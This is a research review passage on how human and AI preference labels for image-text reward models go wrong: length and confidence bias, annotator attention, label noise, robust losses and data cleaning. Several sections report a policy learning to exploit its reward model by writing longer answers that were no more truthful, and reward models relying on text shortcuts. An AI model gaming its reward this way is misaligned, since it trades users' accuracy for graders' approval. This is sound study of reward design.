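A search found no study that tracked people's eyes while they judged responses for hallucination, though one may exist. The closest is *VEGAS* (2026), which introduces a way to score video captions. Participants viewed slides from 30 presentations while webcam software tracked their gaze, and they wrote a short caption after each slide. They had to look at the slides because they had nothing else to write from. Someone comparing two finished responses can judge the text without looking at the image, so these recordings provide little evidence about how people judge responses.

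The method could work for studying how annotators judge responses. The researchers accepted recordings with as few as ten gaze samples a second, which is enough to show whether an annotator ever looked from the text to the picture, but not whether they read the price card. Even a perfect gaze record can't show that someone noticed an error. For example, the people who labelled COCO's photographs were looking for objects and still mistook a scooter for a motorcycle.

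In *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), graduate students compared detailed captions of high-resolution photographs, taking an average of 142 seconds per comparison. Captions by two of the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, average 148 and 140 words on a related benchmark, if the published lengths count words. Reading both captions at 240 words a minute takes 72 seconds, which leaves 70 seconds to study the image and decide. These annotators had time to check many details. But the average may include a few people who rushed and a few who left the page open while away, and Cheng and colleagues don't report the spread.

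Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report how often annotators zoomed in, or what labels people gave with the image hidden.

### Longer responses that were no truer

LLaVA-RLHF provides some indirect evidence. Sun and colleagues found that training the model against the plain reward model taught it to write longer responses that were no less prone to hallucination. They used two tests, both graded by GPT-4. LLaVA-Bench rates answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4, which is set at 100. MMHal-Bench, their own hallucination test, scores answers from 0 to 6. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

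| Training | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 13 billion | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with added facts and rewards | 13 billion | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Reinforcement learning with the larger plain reward model added 7.1 points on LLaVA-Bench and nothing on MMHal-Bench. The version of GPT-4 that graded both tests could not see images. On MMHal-Bench it worked from a list of objects and a human-written answer, so it could mistake a true detail for an invention if the written answer left that detail out. Sun and colleagues also warn that automatic graders may favour wordy answers, which could account for part of the gain on LLaVA-Bench.

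The final models were not clearly more truthful either. At 7 billion parameters, the MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.76 to 2.05, but the share of answers with a hallucination also rose, from 67% to 68%. At 13 billion, the score rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the share from 55% to 57%. The score can rise even when hallucinations don't fall, because it also depends on how informative the answers are.

Sun and colleagues' three evaluators still preferred the answers the models gave after reinforcement learning. Out of 96 comparisons for each model size, they chose the new answer over the old one by 35 to 20 for the smaller model and 49 to 11 for the larger. MMHal-Bench also has 96 questions, so the evaluators probably saw the same ones. They may not have been told to put accuracy first, since the study was meant to test helpfulness.

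One of Sun and colleagues' examples of success shows what people may have liked. Asked where a photograph was taken, the fine-tuned model answered in eight words that it was the Houston airport. After reinforcement learning, the model gave a 59-word answer that placed the scene in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and cited a sign giving the airport's name. Houston has two large airports, and the reference answer mentions only a slogan welcoming people to the city. The longer answer may be right, but a reader who didn't check the sign would have no reason to doubt it even if it were wrong.

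### The length penalty

To discourage padding, Sun and colleagues added a term to the reward:

length term = c × (tokens in the response / 896)

The coefficient c is −10 for general questions and −40 for requests for a detailed description. About 45 extra tokens therefore lower a detailed description's score by two points. To break even, the longer description would need a two-point lead before the length penalty, which corresponds to 88% confidence under the reward model that it is the better response. For general questions, it takes 179 extra tokens to lower the score by two points.

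For complex reasoning questions, c is +2.5, so longer answers score slightly higher. The smaller model also gained the most on these questions on LLaVA-Bench, where its score rose by 14.5 points after the full training, compared with a little over 4 each for conversation and detailed description.

The penalty applies equally to true claims, such as the correct price on the card, and false ones, such as the presence of a customer who isn't there. It can therefore reduce the number of false claims only by reducing the total number of claims.

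### Biased labels or a weak reward model

Workers may have rewarded detail, and the reward model learned to do the same. Or they may have chosen carefully, based on errors the reward model couldn't detect, so it learned to rely on features of the text that it could detect, such as length. The remedy depends on which is true, because better labels won't help if the reward model can't read details in the image such as the price card.

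Sun and colleagues blame the reward model, which started as a copy of the fine-tuned vision-language model and so had the same trouble with images. It predicted the workers' choices only 65% of the time. When they added image captions to its input and trained it on the same human choices, the MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.8 to 2.1. This suggests that the labels contained information about truth that the plain reward model had not learned. However, the full method also added the length penalty and a bonus for correct answers to questions with a known answer, so the captions may not explain the whole improvement.

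The table also contains weak evidence against this explanation. The larger reward model received sharper images than the smaller one but improved only the LLaVA-Bench score. Either the images were still not sharp enough, or sharpness wasn't the only problem.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested how much reward models need the image. They trained reward models on three sets of preferences: *VLFeedback*, made by a different group and labelled by GPT-4V; POVID, in which the losing responses are correct ones with hallucinations inserted; and the human corrections in RLHF-V. They then repeated the training and the test without the images.

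| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Pairs in which the preferred response is longer | 59.8% | 31.5% | 67.8% |

On the human corrections, removing the images lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Length explains some of this. A rule that always chose the longer response would be right 67.8% of the time, so annotators evidently added words more often than they removed them, even though deleting an invented object shortens a response. The text-only model did much better than this rule and remained accurate on a subset in which longer and shorter responses won equally often, so it must have picked up other patterns in the wording.

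RLHF-V's annotators had to look at the pictures because they had to correct the errors, and nobody can change "2 euros" to "3 euros" without reading the card. A reward model can learn to ignore the image even when the annotators looked at it, because the correct text differs from the incorrect text in ways unrelated to the image. The same could have happened with LLaVA-RLHF, which Li and colleagues did not test.

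These shortcuts fail on unfamiliar datasets. The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on fresh examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 68.1% on examples from the other two datasets. Li and colleagues found that, on these unfamiliar examples, the standard models' accuracy averaged 39.5 points lower where a text-only model was wrong than where it was right.

The released LLaVA-RLHF comparisons could be used to test whether the workers or the reward model favored detail over accuracy. Careful checkers could pick out, from a sample, the pairs in which the longer response has more errors. If the workers usually chose the longer response in these pairs, they rewarded detail. If they usually chose the shorter one but the reward model scores the longer one higher, the problem is in the reward model. Both could be partly true. About 200 such pairs would give each rate to within 7 percentage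 points. Counting how often the longer response won across all pairs would not be enough, because a longer response can also be the better one.

### Length in human votes

Votes on public websites show a clear association between length and preference. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, analysed 30,000 conversations in which users put a question about an image to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. To separate style from ability, they modelled each vote as

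probability that A wins = σ( strength of A − strength of B + γ × length difference )

where σ is the logistic function, the length difference is on a normalised scale, and γ measures the pull of length. They included formatting and the number of named entities in the same way. Across all questions γ was 0.27, so between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in length raised the chance of winning from 50% to 57%. For requests to describe an image it was 0.46, which gives 61%. For homework questions it was 0.19.

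Chou and colleagues suspect that captions are now good enough that users are choosing between two reasonable answers based on style. Users rejected both answers in 11% of captioning votes, compared with 31% for homework. But users who didn't check the captions would also have rejected few of them. The number of named entities had little effect on captioning votes (0.09), so users were responding to something else about longer captions.

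These voters were unpaid, and nobody told them to penalise hallucinations. Chou and colleagues state that the votes measure preference, not factual accuracy. The model adjusts for each system's overall strength but not for the quality of individual answers. If a system's longer answers are also its more complete ones, part of the 0.46 reflects quality.

Cheng and colleagues offer a stricter test because they tried to prevent length bias. They told annotators to penalise hallucinations strictly, that longer captions "are not inherently better", and to favour the shorter of two equally informative captions. They then measured how well always picking the longer caption would have predicted the annotators' choices, with ties as a possible outcome.

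| Difference in quality between the two models | Two annotators agree | Longer caption wins |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Second largest | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Third largest | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| Smallest | 62.0% | 52.1% |
| Overall | 68.3% | 58.5% |

Overall, guessing that an annotator preferred the longer caption was right almost 10 points less often than going by a second annotator's choice. Much of this accuracy must come from better models writing fuller captions, since the guess works best where the models differ most. Among closely matched models it was right 52.1% of the time, which is still better than chance if ties were at all common. If 10% of judgments were ties, random guesses with the same share of ties would match only 41.5% of the time.

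Whether this amounts to bias depends on what the extra words contained. Coverage of the image was one of the criteria, so an annotator who followed the instructions would often choose the longer caption. The students also did not simply reward length. When Cheng and colleagues ranked all the models as if the longer caption always won, the ranking correlated with the human one at 0.71, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o's judgements.

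Some annotators dislike long captions. For *RubiCap* (2026), a method for training captioning models, expert annotators compared captions from several sources. They complained that a 32-billion-parameter model wrote long captions full of nested bullet points, which they found hard to read. They preferred captions from *RubiCap*'s 7-billion-parameter model in 70% of the comparisons that included it. The length bias in public votes may therefore depend on how easy the extra text is to read.

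### Confident wording

Researchers have to vary style on purpose to learn whether it causes people to miss errors, because votes collected during ordinary use can't show this. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this with text. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers then marked, yes or no, whether each response contained various types of error. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

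The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the response sounded authoritative. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written in the models' normal style, while the researchers found fewer. A separate group rated the overall quality of assertive responses higher, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality ratings. That correlation alone doesn't show bias, since good answers may sound more assertive.

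If the result carries over to images, more annotators would miss the error in "a card gives the price as 2 euros" than in "the price on the card may be 2 euros". It might not carry over, because people tend to rely on tone when checking is hard. Checking a fact in a how-to guide can require a search, but annotators have the photograph beside the response and can see at a glance that it shows no customer.

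But annotators could see some of the evidence in Hosking and colleagues' study too. One error type was inconsistency, where a response misrepresents information in the request, and for the summaries the request included the article. Annotators missed inconsistencies as well, and again missed more of them in assertive text. Having the evidence on screen is evidently not enough if using it takes effort.

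Some claims about an image take much longer to check than others. An annotator can confirm a green apron in a second but may need half a minute to count the people in a crowd or read small print. Confident wording probably does little harm to judgements about large, obvious objects and more to judgements about counts, text and background details. An experiment could test this by giving annotators the same claims about the same images in assertive and cautious wording.

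### Evidence that annotators do look

Raters can separate accuracy from style when they must judge each on its own. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (Tanti, 2019) had five people judge captions of 200 photographs. Each photograph had four machine-written captions and one written by a person, but the raters believed all five were machine-written. They ticked one box if a caption was accurate, even if it was in poor English, and another if it was fluent, even if it had nothing to do with the picture.

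| | Raters satisfied with accuracy | Raters satisfied with fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 87.1% | 65.7% |
| Machine captions, four systems | 27.4% to 33.7% | 72.9% to 80.8% |

The raters found the machine captions more fluent but far less accurate than the human ones, so they were not judging accuracy by how well a caption read. But the mistakes were easy to spot, because the captions were only about ten words long and the machine captions came from small models that made gross errors. It would be much harder to spot the mistake in a 150-word description that is wrong only about the number of crates in the picture.

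Cheng and colleagues' worked examples show that annotators can catch small errors in long captions too. The annotators rejected a caption that called a car undamaged in favour of one that mentioned a scrape along its side. They also preferred a caption that correctly described the text on a window as reversed to one that misread it, and they marked down a caption of a car showroom for its speculation that the dealer had a large stock. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate their guidelines, so the examples don't show how often students are this attentive. *RubiCap*'s annotators likewise noticed that human captions gave more precise object counts than the models' captions, which they could tell only by counting the objects themselves.

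LLaVA-RLHF's form opened with a question about hallucinations, which may have prompted workers to check the image, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether it did. They could have given half the workers the usual question of which response is better, then compared how often each group caught known errors. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were also asked explicitly about factual errors, and they still missed some. Asking probably helps, but a worker can answer from a general impression of the text.

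### Designs that make people look

Gold items are the most common safeguard. Hosking and colleagues paired some responses with a response to a different request, and crowdworkers correctly rated the misplaced one lower more than 97% of the time. Yet the crowdworkers who marked specific types of error in that study missed some factual errors. An item with an obvious fault can show that annotators are reading, but not that they check details.

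A better gold item for images is a fluent response with one planted error that annotators can find only by checking the picture. The error should be in the longer response for half of the items and in the shorter one for the other half. An annotator who checks the picture will do about equally well on both halves, while one who goes by length will get one half right and the other wrong. If a tenth of the items are gold, a worker who labels 540 comparisons sees 54 of them. Someone who guesses will get about 27 right and someone who is right 90% of the time will get about 49, so the two are easy to tell apart. A worker who labels only 30 comparisons sees three gold items and has a one-in-eight chance of guessing all three correctly.

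Fang and colleagues don't report how much their gold items or other checks improved the labels. They paid annotators by the hour, between $7.43 and $9.65, which removes the reward for rushing. Cheng and colleagues' platform discarded any answer given in under five seconds and alerted an expert when an annotator was consistently faster than average. The five-second rule catches only the most careless annotators, since reading two captions takes over a minute. Cheng and colleagues don't report a measured effect for either check.

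An image-hidden control would directly measure whether annotators use the image. Researchers would give some annotators the same pairs without the image and see how often they chose the same response as annotators who had it. LLaVA-RLHF's workers agreed with each other 69% of the time. If people without the image matched them 66% of the time, the image had contributed almost nothing to the labels, whereas a 52% match would mean it had contributed nearly everything. A figure in between would be harder to interpret, because annotators can sometimes spot an implausible claim from the text alone. Li and colleagues' text-only reward models apply the same control to machines, but as RLHF-V shows, they can't be used to tell whether human annotators looked at the image.

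Claim-by-claim questions stop annotators from skipping a detail, but one answer can still influence the next. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in a response when it was paired with the wrong request, although its facts were just as true. The researchers suspect that people form an early impression that affects the rest of their answers. *VCap*'s procedure guards against this by having annotators check a proposition against the image before they compare it with the caption.

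Another option is to have annotators point at the evidence. To accept "a card gives the price as 2 euros", an annotator would have to click on the card and type the number on it. Software could then compare different annotators' clicks. This works well for objects that are present, but if an object such as a scale is absent, the annotator could only mark where it ought to be.

In *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (2020), Pont-Tuset, Uijlings and colleagues had annotators describe an image aloud while moving the mouse over whatever they were talking about, which ties the words to places in the image. The study collected descriptions rather than judgements, but annotators comparing responses could be recorded in the same way, saying what is wrong with each response while pointing to the relevant part of the image. This would take longer than a click, and the mouse trace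 would show where annotators pointed but wouldn't prove that they looked carefully.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

These checks all assume that a person is doing the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and the style of the summaries. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so annotators may be less tempted to use a model, but it would also be harder to detect because a click leaves no text to analyse.

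LLaVA-RLHF's annotations were collected in 2023, when, as Sun and colleagues note, the public GPT-4 interface accepted only text. If a worker had pasted the two responses into it, GPT-4 would have judged them without the picture, which would have favored fluent detail. Later chatbots can also read the image, so their verdicts are better informed. But a dataset built on those verdicts still consists of AI labels paid for at human rates, and it carries over any preference the chatbot has for length.

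Chatbot use also undermines the other safeguards. Two workers who consult the same chatbot will agree, even where it is wrong. A capable chatbot will pass most gold items and can easily write the 60-word rationales that Fang and colleagues require. Speech is harder to fake. For *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), Deitke, Clark and colleagues had annotators talk about each image for 60 to 90 seconds and treated the recordings as evidence that the descriptions had not come from a vision-language model. A worker could still read a chatbot's answer aloud, but would have to sound convincing and, if the form also records mouse movements, point at the right parts of the image while speaking.

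## What label noise does to a reward model

Even with a well-designed form, annotators get some labels wrong, and the reward model learns from those labels too. Researchers can rarely recheck every label against its image, but they can estimate how many are wrong from how often annotators agree.

### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose two annotators each pick the more accurate of two responses with probability p, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

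agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

At the 69% agreement of LLaVA-RLHF's workers, p is 0.81. Two workers would both be right on 65% of pairs, both be wrong on 4% and disagree on the other 31%. About 19% of single labels would be wrong.

### What the reward model's 65% means

The reward model that Sun and colleagues trained chose the same response as the workers on 65% of 500 held-out comparisons. They call this near the workers' 69% agreement, but that comparison understates how much the model had left to learn, because 69% is the rate at which two fallible workers agree with each other. A model that always picked the more accurate response would match a worker whenever the worker was right, which is 81% of the time.

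For a model that picks the more accurate response with probability q, the score against workers' labels is

measured accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

The first term covers pairs where the model and the label are both right, and the second covers pairs where both are wrong. If p is 0.81, a measured accuracy of 65% implies a true accuracy of about 74%. The reward model would then be wrong on about 26% of pairs, compared with 19% for a worker.

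With only 500 comparisons, sampling error means the measured score could be anywhere from 61% to 69%, and the true accuracy from about 68% to 81%. The test is too small to show whether the model was worse than a typical worker.

A model can match the majority verdict of a group of people more often than two people match each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators scored 168 images, and pairs of annotators gave the same score 57.6% of the time on average. A model judge matched the majority score 67.9% of the time. The judge agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, so its higher agreement with the majority mostly reflects that the majority score is less noisy than any one person's.

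### When the assumptions fail

The estimate that one label in five is wrong assumes that workers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that on one pair in ten, the less accurate response is so fluent that every worker chooses it. Those pairs add ten points to the agreement rate, though all their labels are wrong. For overall agreement to be 69%, workers would have to be right 78% of the time on the other pairs, and 30% of all labels would be wrong. A perfect reward model would score 70% against these labels, while one that shared the workers' bias on the fluent pairs and was right on the rest would score 80%.

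The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 38% of pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right, and workers guess on the rest. They would again agree on 69% of pairs, but 31% of labels would be wrong, and a perfect model would score only 69%. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) makes the general point that the same agreement score can correspond to very different levels of reliability, depending on which items annotators disagree about.

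If workers err independently and do no worse than guessing on any pair, the best possible score lies between these two cases, from 69% to 81%. It is 69% only if every pair is either obvious or a pure guess.

Text data with five labels per item can show how much items vary in difficulty. *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Allen, Polat and Groth, 2024) compared a GPT-4 classifier with crowdworkers who had judged whether definitions, translations and paraphrases contained hallucinations. The paper's counts imply that two workers agreed 69% of the time, the same rate as in LLaVA-RLHF. The third column below shows how many items would fall into each group if all items were equally hard.

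| Workers' split | Items | Expected if equally hard | Classifier matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 145 | 121 | 62.1% |
| 4 to 1 | 171 | 207 | 85.4% |
| Unanimous | 183 | 171 | 92.9% |

There are more narrow splits and more unanimous items than there would be if all items were equally hard, so annotators' errors are concentrated on hard items. The classifier's results also fit this explanation. It matched the majority label on only 62% of 3-to-2 splits. If all items were equally hard, that majority would be right 81% of the time, and a classifier with this one's accuracy on unanimous items would match it about 76% of the time.

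The counts could be reproduced if workers were right 88% of the time on 65% of items and guessed on the other 35%, which would make single labels 75% accurate. Other mixes would also fit, and comparing image descriptions may be harder or easier than judging these texts. But if LLaVA-RLHF's pairs were similar, one label in four would be wrong, rather than one in five.

### Three labels or three times as many pairs

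The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several and take the majority. With three annotators, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each annotator is correct with probability p = 0.81, a majority vote of three is correct with probability 0.90, which roughly halves the error rate. Five annotators would raise the probability to 0.95. Three labels cost three times as much as one, or about $1 per comparison at LLaVA-RLHF's average price. Using the third annotator only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts with an average of 2.31 labels per comparison.

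The same money could buy labels for new pairs instead. Suppose a project can afford 30,000 labels. It could label 10,000 pairs three times each, with 90% accuracy, or 30,000 pairs once each, with 81%. For random errors, a rough way to compare them is to count how many error-free labels each set is worth:

equivalent error-free labels = pairs × (2 × accuracy − 1)²

The term in brackets is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, which measures the average strength of the correct signal. It is squared because the random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal half as strong needs four times as many labels to stand out equally well.

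| How the project spends 30,000 labels | Pairs | Accuracy | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 81% | 11,400 |
| Third label only after a disagreement | 13,000 | 90% | 8,500 |
| Three labels per pair | 10,000 | 90% | 6,500 |

For training, then, labeling new pairs is a better use of money than collecting more votes on the same pairs, provided that images and responses cost little compared with labels. The case is stronger when items vary in difficulty. In the mix of easy and hard items that fits the SHROOM counts, three votes raise accuracy only from 75% to 80%, because a majority vote doesn't help on items where annotators are guessing.

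Voting is more useful for the held-out comparisons that researchers use to test a reward model. If two models differ by 10 points in true accuracy, their measured accuracies differ by about 6 points when scored against single labels and by 8 when scored against the majority of three. Two extra labels for each of the 500 comparisons that Sun and colleagues held out would have cost about $330.

Neither purchase corrects a bias that most annotators share, and voting makes the resulting labels look more reliable than they are.

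### Random and systematic errors

Random labeling errors shrink the gap a reward model learns between good and bad responses, but the better response still scores higher. Suppose one description is plainly better, but workers accidentally pick the worse one 19% of the time. The training loss is lowest when the model gives the better description an 81% chance of winning, which means scoring it about 1.4 points higher. With error-free labels, that lead could keep growing.

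The smaller lead matters when the reward includes other terms. LLaVA-RLHF, for example, penalizes length, so the better of two detailed descriptions could lose its whole lead by being a sentence or two longer.

Systematic labeling errors train a reward model to score worse responses higher. Suppose that when the shorter of two descriptions is more accurate, 60% of workers still choose the longer one. The loss is then lowest when the model scores the longer, less accurate description 0.41 points higher. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would only make the estimate of this gap more precise.

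In experiments with text, reward models stayed fairly accurate despite random label errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with half its labels replaced by arbitrary ones scored 75.7% on a standard benchmark, compared with 84.3% for a model trained on the original labels. Since an arbitrary label is right about half the time, roughly a quarter of the labels were wrong, slightly more than the estimate for LLaVA-RLHF. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that accuracy held up under moderate label flipping, though the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

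Label noise can therefore damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in a text dataset. Reversing 10% lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two reward models by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The original labels already contained errors, so the true error rates were higher.

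At 50% label noise, the labels carried no information, and using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses worked no better than picking at random. The scores of the chosen responses still rose as the number of candidates increased. The model's scores also correlated more strongly with response length than those of a model trained on the original labels, so noise that favours neither response can still cause a reward model to score longer responses higher.

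Wu then reversed 30% of the labels in two ways. Reversing the labels on pairs with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, while reversing them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Since real errors are more common on hard items, experiments with random flips may understate the harm. But Wu's test is harsher than ordinary confusion, because it made every label on the closest pairs wrong, whereas annotators who can't tell two responses apart still choose the better one about half the time.

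People may not notice when a label differs from their own choice. Wu had 50 people choose between text responses and explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring the rejected response. Several image-text projects ask annotators for a written rationale, but this is therefore a weak check against a mistaken click.

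The clearest sign of a systematic problem in image-text data comes from MM-RLHF, the large human-ranked collection. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 50,000 of its pairs. The model scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF's own benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, another test of image-text reward models, where guessing would give about 50%. A model trained on 50,000 pairs they built themselves scored 77.1% on the first benchmark and 75.9% on the second.

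Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that MM-RLHF's winning responses often come from stronger models, so a reward model can learn to recognise those models' style. This could happen even if every human ranking were correct. To avoid it, they usually had a single model write all the candidate responses to a question.

### Training that allows for wrong labels

If researchers know how often labels are wrong, they can adjust the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimization:

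robust loss = [ (1 − ε) × L(as labelled) − ε × L(reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the share of wrong labels, and L is the ordinary loss, calculated once with the given label and once with the label reversed. At ε = 0.19, the loss with the given label has a weight of 1.31 and the loss with the reversed label has a weight of −0.31. Averaged over right and wrong labels, the reversed terms cancel and the result equals the loss on error-free labels. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information about the correct answer.

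The correction restores the strength of the signal but adds no information, and it amplifies random variation too. It also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which the SHROOM counts contradict. Gains from methods of this type can be small. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports tests of one such correction on three text datasets with artificially flipped labels. The share of variation in the true scores that the reward model explained rose from 8.7% to 13.8% on one dataset, from 39.5% to 41.8% on another and from 64.2% to 68.3% on the third.

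Another approach is to let the model discount labels that it finds implausible. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, made deliberately bad responses by hiding either the image or the question from a model. Some turned out to be perfectly good, so the pairs containing them had misleading labels. Their loss for these pairs is

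loss = (1 − s^k) / k

where s is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner, and k is a number between 0 and 1. When k is close to 0, this is the ordinary loss. Suppose the model gives the labelled winner only a 10% chance. The ordinary loss then pushes its scores with a force of 0.9, while the loss with k = 1 pushes with a force of 0.09. This protects the model from a wrong label, but it also slows learning from a correct label that the model has not yet understood.

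The resulting model mentioned absent objects in 25.7% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, a hallucination test, compared with 29.0% for a model trained on the same data with the ordinary loss. That is a difference of ten descriptions out of 300, which could be due to chance. The gain was larger on a test of whether models rely on prior knowledge instead of the image, where the score rose from 32.2 to 44.0.

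### Filtering and relabelling

Researchers can also try to find wrong labels and remove or reverse them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this with five public image-text datasets, including MM-RLHF and VLFeedback. Several reward models first voted on each pair, and the researchers reversed the labels that the votes contradicted most strongly. They then kept the pairs on which their own reward model agreed with the label, had a group of vision-language models relabel the rest, and dropped ties.

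| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF's benchmark | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own pairs | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| With public datasets as released | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
| With public datasets cleaned | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

Doubling the data with uncleaned pairs made the reward model worse overall, but cleaning the data made it better than it was before the doubling. The cleaned set is only 13,000 pairs smaller, so most of the benefit probably came from changing labels rather than discarding pairs. Some of the public labels came from people and others from models or deliberately inserted errors, so the result doesn't measure human mistakes alone.

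A filter can also introduce errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested this on text by asking people whether they agreed with the filter's decisions. When the filter was one existing reward model, people agreed with 72% of the labels it kept and 61% of those it reversed, so about four in ten reversals were mistakes. When the filter combined two purpose-trained reward models, agreement rose to 86% for kept labels and 92% for reversed ones.

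The number of labels that a filter rejects depends on its instructions. In *Beyond Seeing*, two AI judges checked 8,386 published pairs meant to reduce hallucination, and a pair passed if either judge approved it. They rejected 568 pairs, or 7%. With two worked examples added to the instructions, they rejected 1,254, or 15%. Nobody checked the decisions by hand, so neither figure is a reliable error rate.

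The researchers then had a model repair the rejected pairs and trained on those that passed a second check. On Object HalBench, 36.0% of responses mentioned objects that weren't in the image after training with the first set of instructions and 40.3% with the second, compared with 37.7% after ordinary training on the unfiltered pairs. The filtered versions also used a different loss, so these figures don't isolate the effect of filtering.

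Removing uncertain pairs can improve a reward model without making it better at detecting hallucinations. In *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the 2,500 of 17,000 pairs on which their model's verdicts were least uncertain. Training on these in order of increasing uncertainty raised the model's VL-RewardBench score from 71.4% to 77.2%, mainly through gains on reasoning questions. The score on hallucination questions stayed at 76.5%, and it fell to 68.5% without the ordering.

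In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) got better results by giving easy pairs less weight. The two findings may be compatible, because the 17,000 pairs that Yang and colleagues started from had given even GPT-4o trouble. The easiest of these could still be fairly hard, and the hardest may have had no right answer. Qiu and colleagues worked mainly with automatically built pairs, many of which had obvious errors. They too suspect that the hardest quarter contains wrong labels, but their evidence is mixed, because by one of their two measures of difficulty, training on that quarter produced the fewest descriptions that mentioned absent objects.

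They also trained LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, directly on LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human comparisons. The table gives the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination on three tests. On Object HalBench, only mentions of objects absent from the image count as hallucinations.

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 36.4% | 57% |
| All comparisons weighted equally | 58.3% | 33.7% | 57% |
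| Less weight on easy comparisons | 48.0% | 27.6% | 59% |

Training on the human comparisons with equal weights made the model slightly worse on one test, slightly better on another and no different on the third. Reweighting the same labels clearly improved results on two of the tests, but did not help on MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues' own test. The improvements show that the comparisons contained useful information that ordinary training had missed.

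## When human labels beat GPT-4V labels

GPT-4V's labels cost roughly a hundredth as much as LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons, so paying people makes sense only if their labels are more accurate, or if a model learns something from them that it wouldn't learn from GPT-4V's.

### Agreement between GPT-4V and people

In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) asked three people to compare 100 pairs of responses that GPT-4V had already scored. The annotators judged overall quality, using the same guide as GPT-4V, and agreed with the model 83.1% of the time on average. For VLFeedback, the later paper on the same dataset, Li and colleagues recruited six volunteers and also measured how often people agreed with each other. Half of the pairs came from red-teaming prompts, which are designed to provoke unsafe answers.

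| Sample | Two people agree | A person and GPT-4V agree |
|---|---|---|
| 200 general pairs | 76% | 76% |
| 200 red-teaming pairs | 69% | 71% |

With 200 pairs, sampling error is about 6 points either way, so GPT-4V's true rate on the general pairs could be from 70% to 82%. With 100 pairs, sampling error is about 7 points, and the fall from 83.1% to 76% could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V is a reliable substitute for human annotators. That would follow if people and GPT-4V made mistakes independently and all pairs were equally hard. Under those assumptions, two people who agree on 76% of pairs would each be right on 86% of them, and GPT-4V would also have to be right on 86% to agree with them as often as they agree with each other.

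But the volunteers were judging overall quality, and the average can hide a large difference on the pairs where hallucination matters. Suppose style or helpfulness decides 60% of pairs and a visual error decides the other 40%. Suppose also that people agree with each other on 70% of the first group and 85% of the second, while GPT-4V agrees with them on 80% of the first and 70% of the second. Both averages are 76%, but on the pairs with a visual error, the same formula gives an accuracy of 92% for people and only 74% for GPT-4V.

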